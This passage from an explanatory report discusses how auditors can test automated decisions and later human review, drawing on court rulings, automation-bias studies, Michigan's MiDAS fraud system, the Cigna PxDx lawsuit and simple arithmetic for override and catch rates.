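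An English judge made a similar mistake in *Hippolyte*, a case about the Windrush Scheme, which gives residence rights to some Commonwealth migrants and their children. UK Human Rights Blog's *Substantially Different* (2026) describes how the Home Secretary refused a woman from St Lucia because she had not lived in the UK continuously. The Home Secretary had discretion to make an exception but never considered using it. The judge concluded that the Home Secretary was highly likely to have refused anyway.

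The Court of Appeal overturned this in 2025. There was no evidence of what the Home Secretary would have done, and the judge had assessed the merits himself. The Home Secretary then offered a witness statement, but the court would not admit it because she could have produced it at the first hearing. When an authority has not exercised a discretion at all, a court normally sets the decision aside and sends it back.

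An agency could ask experienced officials to decide a sample of the old files without telling them the original results. If they spared 30 people in 100, the agency could roughly estimate how many people it might need to compensate. It still would not know what an official would have originally decided for any particular person.

A replay can't show whether missing evidence would have changed the outcome, because it uses the same incomplete file. If an agency never asked people for medical records, the corrected program will find none and suspend the same people again. The auditor has to ask them what they would have sent, and allow for the fact that some will no longer have it.

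Even without the missing evidence, a court can sometimes decide whether a defect changed the outcome. In *BUJ v Bromley* (2026), a council decided to close an adult education centre without consulting the people who used it. Green and Rowlands report that the court found this unfair but still refused a remedy. The council had fully explained why it needed to sell property, and the court was satisfied that nothing the users could have said would have changed the council's decision. Automated suspensions often have no such explanation on record.

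Hearings are harder still to reconstruct, because people choose what to say in response to what the decision-maker tells them. In *Smith v Minister for Immigration, Citizenship and Multicultural Affairs* (Federal Court of Australia, 2025), a tribunal had to decide whether a man passed a character test and whether there was another reason to restore his visa. He was bound to fail the test because of his 14-month prison sentence. But the tribunal also failed him on other grounds, including that he was not of good character, without warning him that it might.

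The first judge thought the error was harmless because the man would have failed the character test anyway and the tribunal seemed to have decided the second issue separately. Three appeal judges disagreed. They reasoned that if he had been warned, he might have produced more evidence of his community involvement, which could also have helped him on the second issue. The tribunal had said the decision was not easy, so a little more evidence might have changed the outcome.

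The reasoning in *Smith* applies to replay, although the case did not involve a computer. The appeal judges said that a court should not assume that any part of the process would have stayed the same without the error. Replay relies on that assumption for everything except the corrected step. The assumption is usually safe when the error was a skipped inbox check, but not when it was a missing hearing, because a hearing could have changed the evidence, the arguments and the reasoning.

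The old version of a model may also be unavailable, for example because an organization rented it from a supplier that has since withdrawn it. If the auditor replays the cases on a newer model and 50 outcomes change, some may have changed only because the models differ. The auditor can separate the two effects by running the newer model both with and without the defect, but this measures the defect's effect on the newer model, which is only indirect evidence of its effect on the old one. An organization can reduce this risk by keeping a copy of any model it controls, or by choosing a supplier that promises to keep old versions available for as long as people can challenge the decisions.

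### Defects that count whatever the outcome

Some defects can invalidate a decision even if nobody shows that the result could have been different. According to Administrative Law Matters' *New Material*, Australian courts after *LPDT* treat actual bias, the appearance of bias, and an unreasonable final result this way. German social law has a rule like section 46, but under lexmea's text of *§ 42 SGB X*, an authority that omitted a required hearing and did not validly hold it later cannot rely on the argument that the hearing would have made no difference.

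There are good reasons for such exceptions. Suppose a contractor earns a fee for each suspension and chooses the cutoff score at which the program suspends people. A replay with a neutral cutoff might produce the same suspensions, but the recipients could still reasonably object that someone with a financial interest in the outcome had decided their cases.

Another reason is that someone who was not given a hearing often can't prove what it would have changed, because the hearing is where the evidence would have come out. An agency that could always argue that a hearing would have made no difference would also have little reason to hold hearings for people it expected to refuse. Skipping those hearings would save a lot of money in a program that handles 12,000 cases.

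The main objection is that this rewards technicalities. The first judge in *Bradbury* called the missing assessments a "technical breach" and said that "a modicum of reality needs to enter this discourse". Sending the case back would have used up everyone's time and money, and the authority would have granted the same permission with the same conditions. In *Coulthard* (2025), a claimant challenged the ban on XL Bully dogs because the government had not properly considered its effects on people protected by equality law. A later assessment did comply, and the court found that the outcome would not have been substantially different. Overturning a public safety measure over a mistake in the paperwork would have been disproportionate.

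Defenders of the exceptions can reply that a successful challenger usually wins only a new decision, properly made. The applicant in *Hippolyte* won her appeal but not the right to stay in the UK, because the Home Secretary could consider the discretion and still refuse. This reply is convincing when the new decision could go either way. It is weaker in a case like *Bradbury*, where everyone knows what the new decision will be. It also doesn't account for delay, which alone can be valuable to someone who wants to stop a building project.

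A short list of exceptions meets much of the objection. Bias and the denial of a required hearing belong on it because they affect whether the person had a fair chance at all, which a council's publishing a document a week late usually does not. English courts have not adopted a fixed list. In *Coulthard*, the Court of Appeal said that no category of case automatically qualifies for the public interest exception, so a judge has to consider each case. Deciding case by case avoids absurd results but makes it harder for an agency to know in advance which defects it must treat as serious.

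Before the replay, an auditor should therefore list the defects that the report will include regardless of the result. If the contractor's fee is on that list and the replay changes none of 300 outcomes, the agency may owe little or no compensation, but the auditor should still report the conflict of interest.

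## How people review decisions a machine has already made

A later review can correct a program's mistakes only if the reviewer notices the wrong decisions and changes them. Automation bias is people's tendency to rely too much on a machine's output and discount information that contradicts it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), people may overlook a problem that the system did not flag, or act on its incorrect advice.

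In most of the experiments below, people received a machine's advice before they decided. In a later review, the decision has already taken effect and the reviewer usually knows what it was. The experiments are therefore indirect evidence about later review, although in both situations people see the machine's answer before judging for themselves.

### What people do with wrong answers

In a study summarised in *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 40 mammograms with AI suggestions, 12 of which were deliberately wrong. Inexperienced radiologists gave the correct rating in 79.7% of cases when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists did better, but their accuracy still fell from 82.3% when the suggestion was right to only 45.5% when it was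 wrong.

The gap between those figures may overstate the harm from wrong advice, because correct suggestions could have raised the first figure in each pair. Another study cited in the same paper avoids this problem by comparing the same readers with and without detection software. Wrong prompts from the software made them miss cancers they had identified correctly without it.

People also follow wrong advice from other people. In an experiment by Gaube and colleagues, humans wrote all the advice, but the researchers labelled some of it as coming from an AI. Participants were significantly less accurate when the advice was wrong, whichever label it carried. An auditor should be just as careful about a second reviewer who first reads a colleague's conclusion as about one who first reads a machine's.

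HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* describes a University of Washington experiment in which participants chose three of five job candidates to interview. Four were qualified and had equal credentials, and their names or affiliations signalled their race. Participants chose first without AI, and then with simulated AI recommendations that were neutral, moderately biased or severely biased. Their choices mirrored the bias in the recommendations. Because the credentials were equal, participants could not tell from the applications that a biased recommendation had picked the wrong person.

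### Hiring and lending with a biased adviser

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues) describes a larger experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, in which professionals knew that their AI adviser might discriminate. The researchers first recruited 528 people in Italy and Germany to act as applicants. The applicants added up numbers for five minutes, as a test of work performance, and played a game in which they chose how much borrowed money to return. The researchers used the results to train models that predicted who would be a good employee or borrower.

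The researchers then asked 1,411 human resources and banking professionals to choose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. 460 professionals had no AI advice, 474 had advice from a "fair" model that ignored gender and nationality, and 477 had advice from a "generic" model that used both. The generic model strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told participants that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. Each participant's pay depended on how well one of the applicants they chose had performed.

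In one study, participants were no more likely to follow a fair AI model than a generic one that discriminated. Participants without AI advice tended to favour women. Those advised by the fair model showed no such preference, while those advised by the generic model discriminated against women and Italians. Neither a warning nor having a human make the choice prevented discrimination.

But even when the AI rated one applicant two grades above the other, participants chose the higher-rated applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned significantly more by always following the AI. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe their result as algorithm aversion, a reluctance to use a machine's advice, rather than automation bias.

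A program's advice can change the overall result even if people often reject it. Suppose employers make 1,000 choices between an equally qualified man and woman, and without advice they choose the man 500 times and the woman 500 times. If advice from a biased program leads them to switch from the woman to the man in just 50 cases, they will hire 550 men and 450 women. An auditor who saw that the employers often rejected the program's advice might wrongly conclude that they were correcting its bias.

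The experiment is weaker evidence about real hiring. Participants saw six facts about each applicant and could not interview anyone. The generic model also scored about 92% on the researchers' measure of accuracy, compared with 85% for the fair model, so participants had a financial reason to follow it. The researchers did not test the models on separate data, which makes both scores less reliable.

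In follow-up interviews with 13 participants, professionals put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness. They also wanted more guidance on when to override an AI, and complained that they received no feedback on whether their decisions had been right. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends giving decision-makers that guidance, along with data on their own performance and possible biases.

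### Why reviewers defer

A reviewer who sees the machine's answer first may anchor on it, treating it as a starting point and adjusting too little. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a paper on AI systems that look for security flaws, notes that people rely less on an AI's wrong answers when they have to decide before seeing its recommendation. An organisation can do something similar in a later review by withholding the machine's decision until the reviewer has written down their own.

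A heavy workload can make reviewers defer to decisions they would disagree with after careful reading. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* identifies people's preference for mental shortcuts as a strong predictor of automation bias. The testers in Anthropic's experiment, for example, let more dangerous commands through as a session went on. Fewer cases or more reviewers would help, but hiding the machine's answer would not fix the problem, because tired reviewers can also reach their own conclusions too quickly.

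A reviewer may also lack the information needed to disagree with the decision. Rereading an incomplete file, like rerunning the automated decision on it, can't supply what is missing. Extra time won't help unless the reviewer can ask the person affected for that information.

Organisations often try to help reviewers by having the program explain its answer. *Trusting the Tool* reports mixed evidence on whether this works. Explanations can make people rely on an AI too much, but they reduce this problem when checking the answer is easier than working it out alone. For example, if a program explains that it refused a claim because the accident happened after the policy expired, the reviewer can compare the two dates. If the explanation is that the claim resembles past frauds, the reviewer may be persuaded but has no simple way to check it.

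Explanations about fairness may work differently. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) reports that such explanations made decisions fairer in an experiment on parole. The experiment measured automation bias by how often participants agreed with the AI's recommendations. Agreement alone doesn't establish bias, because someone who agrees with 90% of recommendations may be following the AI blindly or may have found that 90% were right. The experiment also measured accuracy, which helps to distinguish the two.

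Even a reviewer who spots a mistake may let it stand if disagreeing takes more work than agreeing. Suppose an officer has 90 cases and needs three minutes to read each one. She can accept the program's decision with one click, but needs another ten minutes to write reasons for rejecting it. She finishes in four and a half hours if she accepts every decision, but needs nine and a half hours if she rejects 30. The organisation could require short reasons for both answers, or allow enough time for the rejections.

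CSG Government Solutions, a consultancy, advised Michigan's unemployment agency to adopt a process with a similar imbalance. As the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan describes the proposal in *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC* (2020), a new computer system would recommend decisions for an examiner to review. An examiner who wanted to decide otherwise would need a manager's approval, while one who agreed with the system apparently would not. Requiring approval could have stopped careless overrides, but it would also have given examiners a reason to accept recommendations they doubted.

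### How Michigan's system found fraud

In October 2013 the agency introduced the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, which could accuse people of unemployment fraud and start collecting money from them without anyone considering their cases. The court called it "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence", because it followed logic trees, which are fixed sequences of questions that lead to a result.

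MiDAS looked for differences between what employers and claimants had reported, but some of those differences came from the agency's own arithmetic. According to another opinion from the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, the system spread a person's income for a quarter evenly across every week. Someone might earn $6,500 in the first five weeks of a quarter, lose their job, and truthfully report no income for the other eight. Spreading the $6,500 over 13 weeks would make it look as if they had earned $500 in each week they claimed benefits.

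When MiDAS found a difference, it sent the person a questionnaire. They had 10 days to reply if they had chosen electronic correspondence and 14 days if they used paper. The system had no way to assess intent, but if they did not reply in time, its logic trees required a finding that they had intentionally committed fraud. Certain multiple-choice answers led to the same finding, even if the person indicated that any false information was unintentional.

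MiDAS usually made these decisions at night. People had 30 days to appeal, but many learned of the finding too late because of errors in notifying them. Those who did not appeal received a demand for the overpaid benefits, interest and a penalty of two to four times the overpayment. If they didn't pay, the state could take their tax refunds and then part of their wages.

Patti Jo Cahoo stopped receiving benefits in June 2013. An examiner opened a fraud case against her in May 2014, and MiDAS posted a questionnaire to her online account. She did not respond, and later admitted that she periodically deleted the agency's emails because she was no longer seeking benefits. A year later the agency found that she had committed fraud and demanded $34,475, including a $28,380 penalty.

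Staff could also make fraud determinations, but they used the same logic trees as the computer, so their involvement did not necessarily add any judgement. An employee who opened a case and found an unanswered questionnaire would apply the same rule and reach the same result.

The agency's witnesses also contradicted its records about who had decided some cases. A witness testified that an examiner had made the fraud determinations against Kristen Mendyk, but the records marked each stage of those decisions "batch", which meant the step was automatic. The stages changed within seconds of each other, between 8 p.m. and 1 a.m.

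The agency turned off automatic fraud decisions in August 2015. The director did this after staff told her that the system was finding fraud too often, according to a 2021 ruling in the same case by the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan. The following month, the US Department of Labor warned her that an automated system was not allowed to make these determinations. She argued that the regulations contained no such limit, but in November the department formally found that the agency had broken them.

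### Comparing the reversal rates

The state then reviewed the findings and published results in stages. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported a 93% error rate in the first cases. The Associated Press (2017) put the number of these cases at 22,427 out of about 53,600. The agency published an interim figure for cases with some staff involvement (*Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations*, 2017) and the final results (*Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases*, 2017).

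| Results published | Cases reviewed | Fraud findings reversed |
|---|---|---|
| December 2016 | 22,427 decided by computer | 93% |
| May 2017 | 14,454 with some staff involvement | 47.5% |
| August 2017 | 40,195 decided by computer | 85% |
| August 2017 | 22,589 opened by computer and referred to an investigator | 44% |

The 93% figure covers only the first part of the review, so the better comparison is between the two final rates, 85% and 44%. The review was not a controlled comparison, so the difference between these rates does not show that involving a person halved the number of mistakes.

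Nobody assigned cases to investigators at random. If the computer tended to refer cases with stronger evidence, the findings in those cases would have survived more often even if the investigators had contributed nothing, but if it referred the most doubtful cases, the figures may understate how much the investigators helped. The final totals also exclude 4,955 cases already resolved through appeals, and people who appealed may have differed from those who did not.

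The agency's categories also seem to have changed. In May 2017 it described about 28,000 cases as having some staff involvement, but in August it counted 22,589 that the computer had referred to an investigator. The number of cases decided by computer went from "more than 20,000" to 40,195. The agency did not explain these changes in its August statement. Cases like Mendyk's show why an auditor would want to check the classification against the logs.

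A reversal also did not prove that the person had been entitled to the money. The agency said that in most reversals, people had received benefits they were not entitled to but had not intended to commit fraud. By May 2017, 72% of the reversals in cases with staff involvement had come from averaging wages over a quarter, a practice the Department of Labor had since disallowed. Reviewers reversed findings based on averaged wages unless an employer supplied a weekly breakdown, which was often difficult to obtain. Another 15% of the reversals came after the agency contacted the claimant and received new information.

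To measure the investigators' effect, the agency would have had to send them a random half of the flagged cases and let the computer decide the rest. Reviewers who did not know which cases had gone to an investigator could then have applied the same standard to all of them.

Even without that comparison, the 44% rate shows that the agency later withdrew about 9,900 fraud findings in cases it had referred to an investigator. Referral did not prevent those findings, though it may have helped in other cases.

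### The lawsuits

The settlement of *Zynda v. Arwood*, an early lawsuit against agency officials, required the state to suspend collection and review the fraud findings. The agency announced the agreement in *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer determined fraud cases* (2017). By August 2017 it was refunding more than $20.8 million. Michigan also passed a law against basing fraud determinations only on discrepancies identified by a computer.

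Other people sued for damages, including Grant Bauserman. In December 2014 the agency demanded $19,910 from him, and he protested through its website. It took his tax refund the following June, before reviewing the information he sent. In September 2015 it declared the findings against him "null and void", and it later returned his money. In *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), four of the Michigan Supreme Court's seven judges held that he and others could seek damages from the state for violating their constitutional right to due process, which includes notice and a chance to be heard. The court did not decide whether their allegations were true.

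The claimants had less success against individual officials in federal court. In *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023), the US Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit held that two agency supervisors had qualified immunity, which protects officials unless they violated clearly established law. The appeal concerned only four people because the trial court had refused to let the case proceed as a class action. They had received notices and a chance to appeal before the state took any money, and the appeals court found no precedent that clearly made those procedures inadequate. It did not decide whether the procedures were constitutional. Claims against two private contractors were still pending.

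### When people improve on the machine

People can also be too sceptical of a machine. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* cites research by Madhavan and Wiegmann in which people penalised machine experts more heavily than human ones for the same error rate. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment rejected advice that would have earned them more money. A reviewer this sceptical might catch more wrong decisions but would also change more correct ones.

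*Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026), a paper critical of vague claims about human oversight, summarises what Vaccaro and colleagues found in over a hundred studies of people and AI working together. On average, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone. Combining them brought gains when the AI was not better than the people, but when it was, the combination did worse than the AI alone. These averages don't show that using AI made people worse at their work, because a combination can do better than the person alone and still do worse than the AI alone.

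Simple arithmetic helps to explain this pattern. Let e be the machine's error rate, c the share of its wrong decisions that a reviewer corrects, and h the share of its right decisions that the reviewer spoils. Review reduces the total number of errors only if:

e·c > (1−e)·h, or equivalently e > h/(c+h)

Suppose a reviewer corrects 40% of wrong decisions and spoils 5% of right ones. Review then reduces the total number of errors only if the machine's error rate exceeds about 11%. If the machine makes 100 mistakes in 1,000 decisions, the reviewer fixes 40 but adds 45. If it makes 300 mistakes, the reviewer fixes 120 and adds 35.

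The calculation assumes that c and h stay the same as the machine improves, which may not be true. It also counts all mistakes as equally serious, though an agency might reasonably accept 45 wrongly continued payments to prevent 40 wrongful fraud accusations.

Michigan's experience suggests that reviewers also need room to disagree with the computer and access to new information. Before August 2015, staff who followed the logic trees had little room to reach a different result from the computer. The reviewers in 2016 and 2017 had to ask whether each person had intended to commit fraud, and they could obtain information that the original decision-maker had lacked. By the time they considered the cases with staff involvement, the agency had also stopped treating averaged wages as proof. They reversed most of the decisions they reviewed, even though those decisions had taken effect years earlier.

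The staff who warned the director in 2015 had noticed that the system was finding fraud too often. That is hard to see from one case, because an employee finds only an unanswered questionnaire in the file, and some people who don't answer have committed fraud. It is much easier to see from the totals, so reviewers should know how often a program reaches each result as well as what it decided in the case they are reviewing.

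## Testing whether a later review was real

The manager at the fictional agency signed off on 5,000 suspensions in ten hours. To test whether that was a real review, an auditor can check whether the manager could have considered the cases, and can measure how well the review separated wrong suspensions from right ones.

The auditor needs evidence of both how carefully the reviewer checked the files and whether the decisions were correct. A careful reviewer can miss mistakes that are hard to see, and someone who approves files without reading them can still be right if the program made the correct decision.

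### What a reviewer needs

A reviewer needs information, competence, time, authority and independence. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, proposes similar conditions for people who oversee AI systems that write and test software, with a measurable indicator for each. The ICO's *Human review*, part of the UK regulator's audit toolkit, covers much of the same ground for decisions that use personal data. Applied to the agency, their advice gives an auditor the following list:

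| Need | What it means for the manager | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Seeing the recipient's messages as well as the program's result | Access logs, a copy of the review screen, case records with missing fields |
| Competence | Being able to decide a suspension without the program | Qualifications, training records, results on test files with known mistakes |
| Time | Having long enough to read each file | Caseload, length of the queue, time spent on each file |
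| Authority | Being able to lift a suspension | Account permissions, earlier reversals that took effect |
| Independence | Having no stake in the pipeline's success | Reporting lines, a register of conflicts of interest |

The authority row needs a practical test, because a job description may let the manager reverse any suspension while the software offers only an "approve" button. The auditor can ask the manager to reverse a test case and then check whether the payment restarts.

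Ghanem suggests that, where reviewers record their own judgement before seeing the machine's, organisations measure how many cases have such a record and how often it disagreed with the machine. These are reasonable proposals, but his paper reports no new experiment, so there is no proof that they identify good reviewers. The ICO expects organisations to log each override with the reviewer's reasons, and to be able to re-examine cases if a reviewer proves unreliable. Its toolkit still cites Article 22 of the UK GDPR, which Parliament has replaced, but the practical checks don't depend on that article.

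Article 14 of the EU's AI Act will require human oversight of high-risk AI systems. As Ghanem summarises the Act, developers must design these systems so that the people in charge can oversee them effectively, intervene or halt them, and stay aware of automation bias. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending law that took effect on 27 July postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028.

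Even after those dates, compliance with a design rule will not show that anyone considered a particular case, because a system can have a well-designed override button that nobody has pressed. The auditor would still need the evidence in the table.

### What financial auditors look for besides a signature

Financial auditors have long faced a version of this problem, because companies rely on managers to review and sign off accounts. In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) regulates the auditors of listed companies. Its Auditing Standard No. 5, since renumbered AS 2201, requires these auditors to test whether a company's financial controls are well designed and work in practice.

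PCAOB's *Staff Audit Practice Alert No. 11* (2013) discusses reviews in which a manager compares recorded amounts with expected ones and investigates significant differences. It says that checking whether someone signed off the review "provides little or no evidence by itself" that the review worked. The alert is staff guidance and creates no rules. The Center for Audit Quality (2019) agrees about signatures and adds that asking management how the review works is not sufficient either.

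When auditors assess the design of a review, the PCAOB alert directs them to consider:

- whether the review addresses the mistakes it is supposed to catch;
- how precise it is, including how large a difference has to be before the reviewer investigates;
- the steps for identifying, investigating and resolving differences;
- the reviewer's competence and authority;
- whether reviews happen often enough to catch mistakes before they have a material effect;
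- the information the reviewer uses, including reports that a computer system produced.

Suppose a sales director expected revenue of $10 million in March, but the accounts show $12 million and she signs the report. An auditor would want to know whether the 20% difference should have prompted questions, whom she asked, what they told her and what evidence supported the answer. An email exchange about a large early order, along with the order itself, would give the auditor evidence of a review, which her signature alone barely provides.

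The last item on the list matters a great deal at the fictional agency because its faulty checker marked all 12,000 cases as checked for unread explanations. If the manager's screen showed that mark and the manager trusted it, the review relied on the program that had failed. The manager would have needed to look in the inbox itself.

A review of the agency's decisions has to be more precise than a review of financial accounts, which can miss small errors and still do its job because the accounts as a whole may be right. A manager who compares this month's total suspensions with last month's might notice that the number has doubled, but can't tell that a particular recipient had a good excuse unless someone examines her case.

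The PCAOB also warns auditors not to assume that a control works because they found no errors in the accounts. They have to test the control directly. Similarly, the agency can't prove that the manager reviewed the suspensions by pointing out that few recipients complained. Some may not have known they could complain, and others may have had no grounds to.

Auditors have struggled with these tests. PCAOB inspectors examined 309 audits in their 2010 inspections and found that in 46 of them, or 15%, the firm lacked enough evidence for its opinion on the company's controls. Over the following years, inspectors frequently cited inadequate testing of management reviews.

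### The time test

In ten hours, the manager had an average of 7.2 seconds for each of the 5,000 suspensions. That may be enough time to see that an inbox is empty, but it is not enough to open a letter about a missed appointment, read it and decide whether the excuse is reasonable.

The auditor can replace this guess with a measurement by timing experienced officials as they work through some of the files. If they average two minutes per file, the manager would have needed about 167 hours to consider all 5,000, and could have considered at most about 300 in ten hours.

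Very different ways of working can produce the same average. The manager might have spent two minutes on each of 280 files and then approved the other 4,720 in the remaining 40 minutes, at about half a second each. In that case, the manager probably gave only those 280 files a real review. The auditor should check the time spent on each file and whether the software lets someone select a whole page of cases and approve them together.

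Long times are weaker evidence than short ones, because a file may stay open for 20 minutes while the manager is at lunch. Short times can also mislead if the manager read the letters in another system before opening the approval screen. The auditor can check that system's access logs too, but logs do not record what someone thought about a file.

Reviewers tend to have less time per case when a program increases the number of decisions and nobody hires more reviewers. Insurance Thought Leadership's *Why Human Audits of AI Decisions Fail*, an opinion article, gives the example of an insurer that goes from 1,000 decisions a week to 5,000. The insurer might respond by reviewing 10% of the decisions, and later 5%, while still claiming that people review the program's work.

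Reviewing a sample can still be more useful than signing thousands of decisions. If the manager had spent the ten hours reading 300 suspensions chosen at random, about 18 would probably have involved an unread explanation, and the agency would have learned that its checker was broken. Ghanem predicts that, at high volumes, auditing a sample of suitably limited actions catches more errors than requiring approval for each one, but presents this as a hypothesis to be tested. Even if the agency had sampled, the other 4,700 recipients would still have needed a review.

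### Cigna and the 1.2-second denials

A lawsuit in California against the health insurer Cigna has made review time a legal issue. It concerns a process called PxDx, which is short for "procedure-to-diagnosis", according to Courthouse News. The patients who sued allege that an algorithm identifies treatments that do not match preset criteria, and that Cigna's doctors then deny payment for hundreds or thousands of claims at a time without opening the patients' files.

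The allegation about time comes from a March 2023 article by the news organisation ProPublica. According to InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*, the article cited documents showing that Cigna's doctors had denied over 300,000 payment requests in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. The doctors approved the denials before they took effect, so this was not a later review, but the same test of time spent applies.

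Cigna called the article "misleading and inflammatory" and said the resulting lawsuits misunderstood how PxDx works and when the company uses it. In its formal answer to the patients' complaint, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an "algorithm", and denied the paragraph that contains the 1.2-second figure. It described PxDx as a process for handling claims for "high-volume, low-cost tests and treatments", and admitted using it to determine whether certain services were medically necessary.

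The main ruling so far in the case, *Kisting-Leung v. Cigna*, is the US District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025). On a motion to dismiss, a judge generally has to assume that the plaintiffs' factual allegations are true and decide whether they would amount to a breach of the law. The ruling therefore does not establish that the doctors spent 1.2 seconds on each claim.

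Under the health plans, a "Medical Director" was to decide whether treatment was medically necessary. Cigna argued that it had complied, because the patients themselves alleged that doctors used PxDx to issue the denials. Judge Dale Drozd rejected the argument, holding that the plans could not reasonably be read to let an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button".

California law also allows only a licensed physician or another competent licensed health professional to deny a request for care as medically unnecessary. Cigna replied that PxDx lets its doctors review claims and approve or deny them. The judge thought that, on the facts alleged, doctors who spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each request could not even oversee the algorithm.

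Cigna won other parts of the motion. Three of the six plaintiffs, including Suzanne Kisting-Leung, could not pursue their claims about PxDx because the judge found that Cigna had not used it on their requests. A Cigna medical officer stated that the company sends a separate letter after every PxDx denial, and none of the three had one on record. The plaintiffs alleged that Cigna often concealed its use of PxDx, but they produced no evidence. An auditor could have tested the officer's statement by checking whether Cigna sent a letter after each denial in a sample of known PxDx denials.

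All six plaintiffs also failed to show that Cigna owed them the money, because they had not identified the terms of their plans that covered their treatment. The judge allowed them to amend their complaint. Although they had not yet shown that they were owed money, he let three of them continue with the claim that Cigna had breached its duties by leaving medical decisions to PxDx, and two of those three also kept a claim under California's unfair competition law.

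The court has still not decided what happened. According to the parties' *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), filed on 24 August, two plaintiffs remain and Cigna has produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. The parties proposed to finish questioning Cigna's last corporate representative by 15 October 2026, and the plaintiffs would ask by 29 October for permission to represent a wider class of patients. An earlier order set the trial for 30 November 2027.

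Cigna's best defence of its review times would be that comparing two codes is quick. If a doctor only has to check whether a diagnosis is on a list, they may not need to read the patient's file. But the plans promised that a doctor would decide whether treatment was medically necessary, and a patient's history might justify a test even when the diagnosis on the claim form is not on the list. As with the agency's inbox, a second or two may be enough for a simpler check than the one the organisation promised.

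The average also doesn't show what happened in individual cases. A doctor who spent ten minutes on a batch of 500 claims would average 1.2 seconds per claim, but might have studied three files and ignored the rest. Logs showing which files doctors opened and how often they refused to approve a denial would be better evidence than the average alone.

### How many decisions the manager should have changed

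If an auditor knows roughly how often a program is wrong, they can estimate how many decisions a competent reviewer would have changed. As before, e is the program's error rate and c the reviewer's catch rate. Let f be the share of correct decisions that the reviewer wrongly reverses (h in the earlier calculation). Wrong decisions make up a share e of the total, and the reviewer changes a share c of them. Correct decisions make up the remaining 1−e, and the reviewer changes a share f of those. The override rate o is therefore:

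o = e·c + (1−e)·f

The replay of the agency's suspensions put e, the share that were wrong, at about 6%. A suspension counts as wrong here if a working checker would have held it, and as caught if the manager lifted it until an official had read the explanation. At that rate, about 300 of 5,000 suspensions would be wrong and 4,700 right. A reviewer who caught 80% of the wrong ones and reversed 1% of the right ones would change 240 + 47 = 287 suspensions, an override rate of 5.7%.

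Suppose the manager changed only five decisions. Even if all five had been wrong, the manager caught just 5 of about 300 errors, or 1.7%. The formula gives the same limit because its second term can't be negative, so c can be at most o/e, or 0.1%/6% here.

The 95% interval for the 6% error rate was 3.8% to 9.3%. At the lower end, about 190 of the 5,000 suspensions were wrong and the manager caught at most 2.6% of them. At the upper end, about 465 were wrong and the manager caught at most 1.1%. Either way, the manager caught very few. The manager could have caught 80% of the wrong suspensions only if the error rate had been no more than 0.125%, or about six of the 5,000.

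That could have happened if someone had chosen the files selectively. The 6% applies to all 12,000 suspensions, but the agency might have given the manager only the files of recipients whose inboxes were empty. Five changes could then be a very good result. The auditor should find out how the agency chose the 5,000 files and, if possible, measure their error rate.

A low override rate is legitimate when the program is accurate. If only 0.2% of the 5,000 suspensions were wrong, a reviewer who caught 80% of the wrong ones and reversed no correct ones would change just eight. If a program is wrong once in 1,000 cases on average, there is an 82% chance that a reviewer with 200 cases has no mistakes to find. For small caseloads, Ghanem is therefore too strict in arguing that someone who never overrides a machine with a measured error rate above zero is not really reviewing.

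A high override rate is not proof of a good review either. Compare the competent reviewer with someone who reverses 287 suspensions at random:

| | Competent reviewer | Random reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong suspensions changed, of 300 | 240 | about 17 |
| Right suspensions changed, of 4,700 | 47 | about 270 |
| Total changed | 287 | 287 |

The auditor can't tell them apart using only the total, so setting staff a target for overrides would be a mistake. A manager who had to change 5% of decisions could meet the target without reading anything. The reasons in the ICO's override log would help, because a reviewer who chose at random would struggle to explain 287 reversals convincingly. But to measure c and f separately, the auditor needs cases with known right answers.

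### Planting errors

One way to get such cases is to put deliberate mistakes into the reviewer's queue and count how many the reviewer catches. Anthropic used this method when it showed its testers dangerous commands. The ICO's toolkit suggests similar "mystery shopping" exercises with deliberately misleading information, but does not explain how many cases to use or how to interpret the results.

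At the agency, an auditor could create 60 fictitious recipients who had each sent a good explanation before the program suspended them. The files should look like ordinary ones and arrive at random points in the queue. The auditor should also add fictitious files with correct suspensions, to measure how often the manager reverses those. The auditor has to keep the fictitious cases out of the payment system so that no real person loses money because of the test.

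Suppose the manager catches none of the 60. The true catch rate might still be above zero, since an occasional success could simply not have occurred in this test. If the manager catches each error with probability c, independently of the others, the chance of missing all 60 is (1−c)⁶⁰. Setting this equal to 5% gives:

c = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) ≈ 4.9%

If reviewers catch none of 60 planted errors, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that their catch rate is below about 5%. This limit can be approximated by dividing 3 by the number of planted errors, which gives 3/60, or 5%. With only ten planted errors and none caught, the exact limit would be about 26%, so a small test leaves the catch rate uncertain.

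A good score is also uncertain. If the manager catches 48 of the 60, the measured rate is 80%, but the 95% Wilson interval runs from about 68% to 88%.

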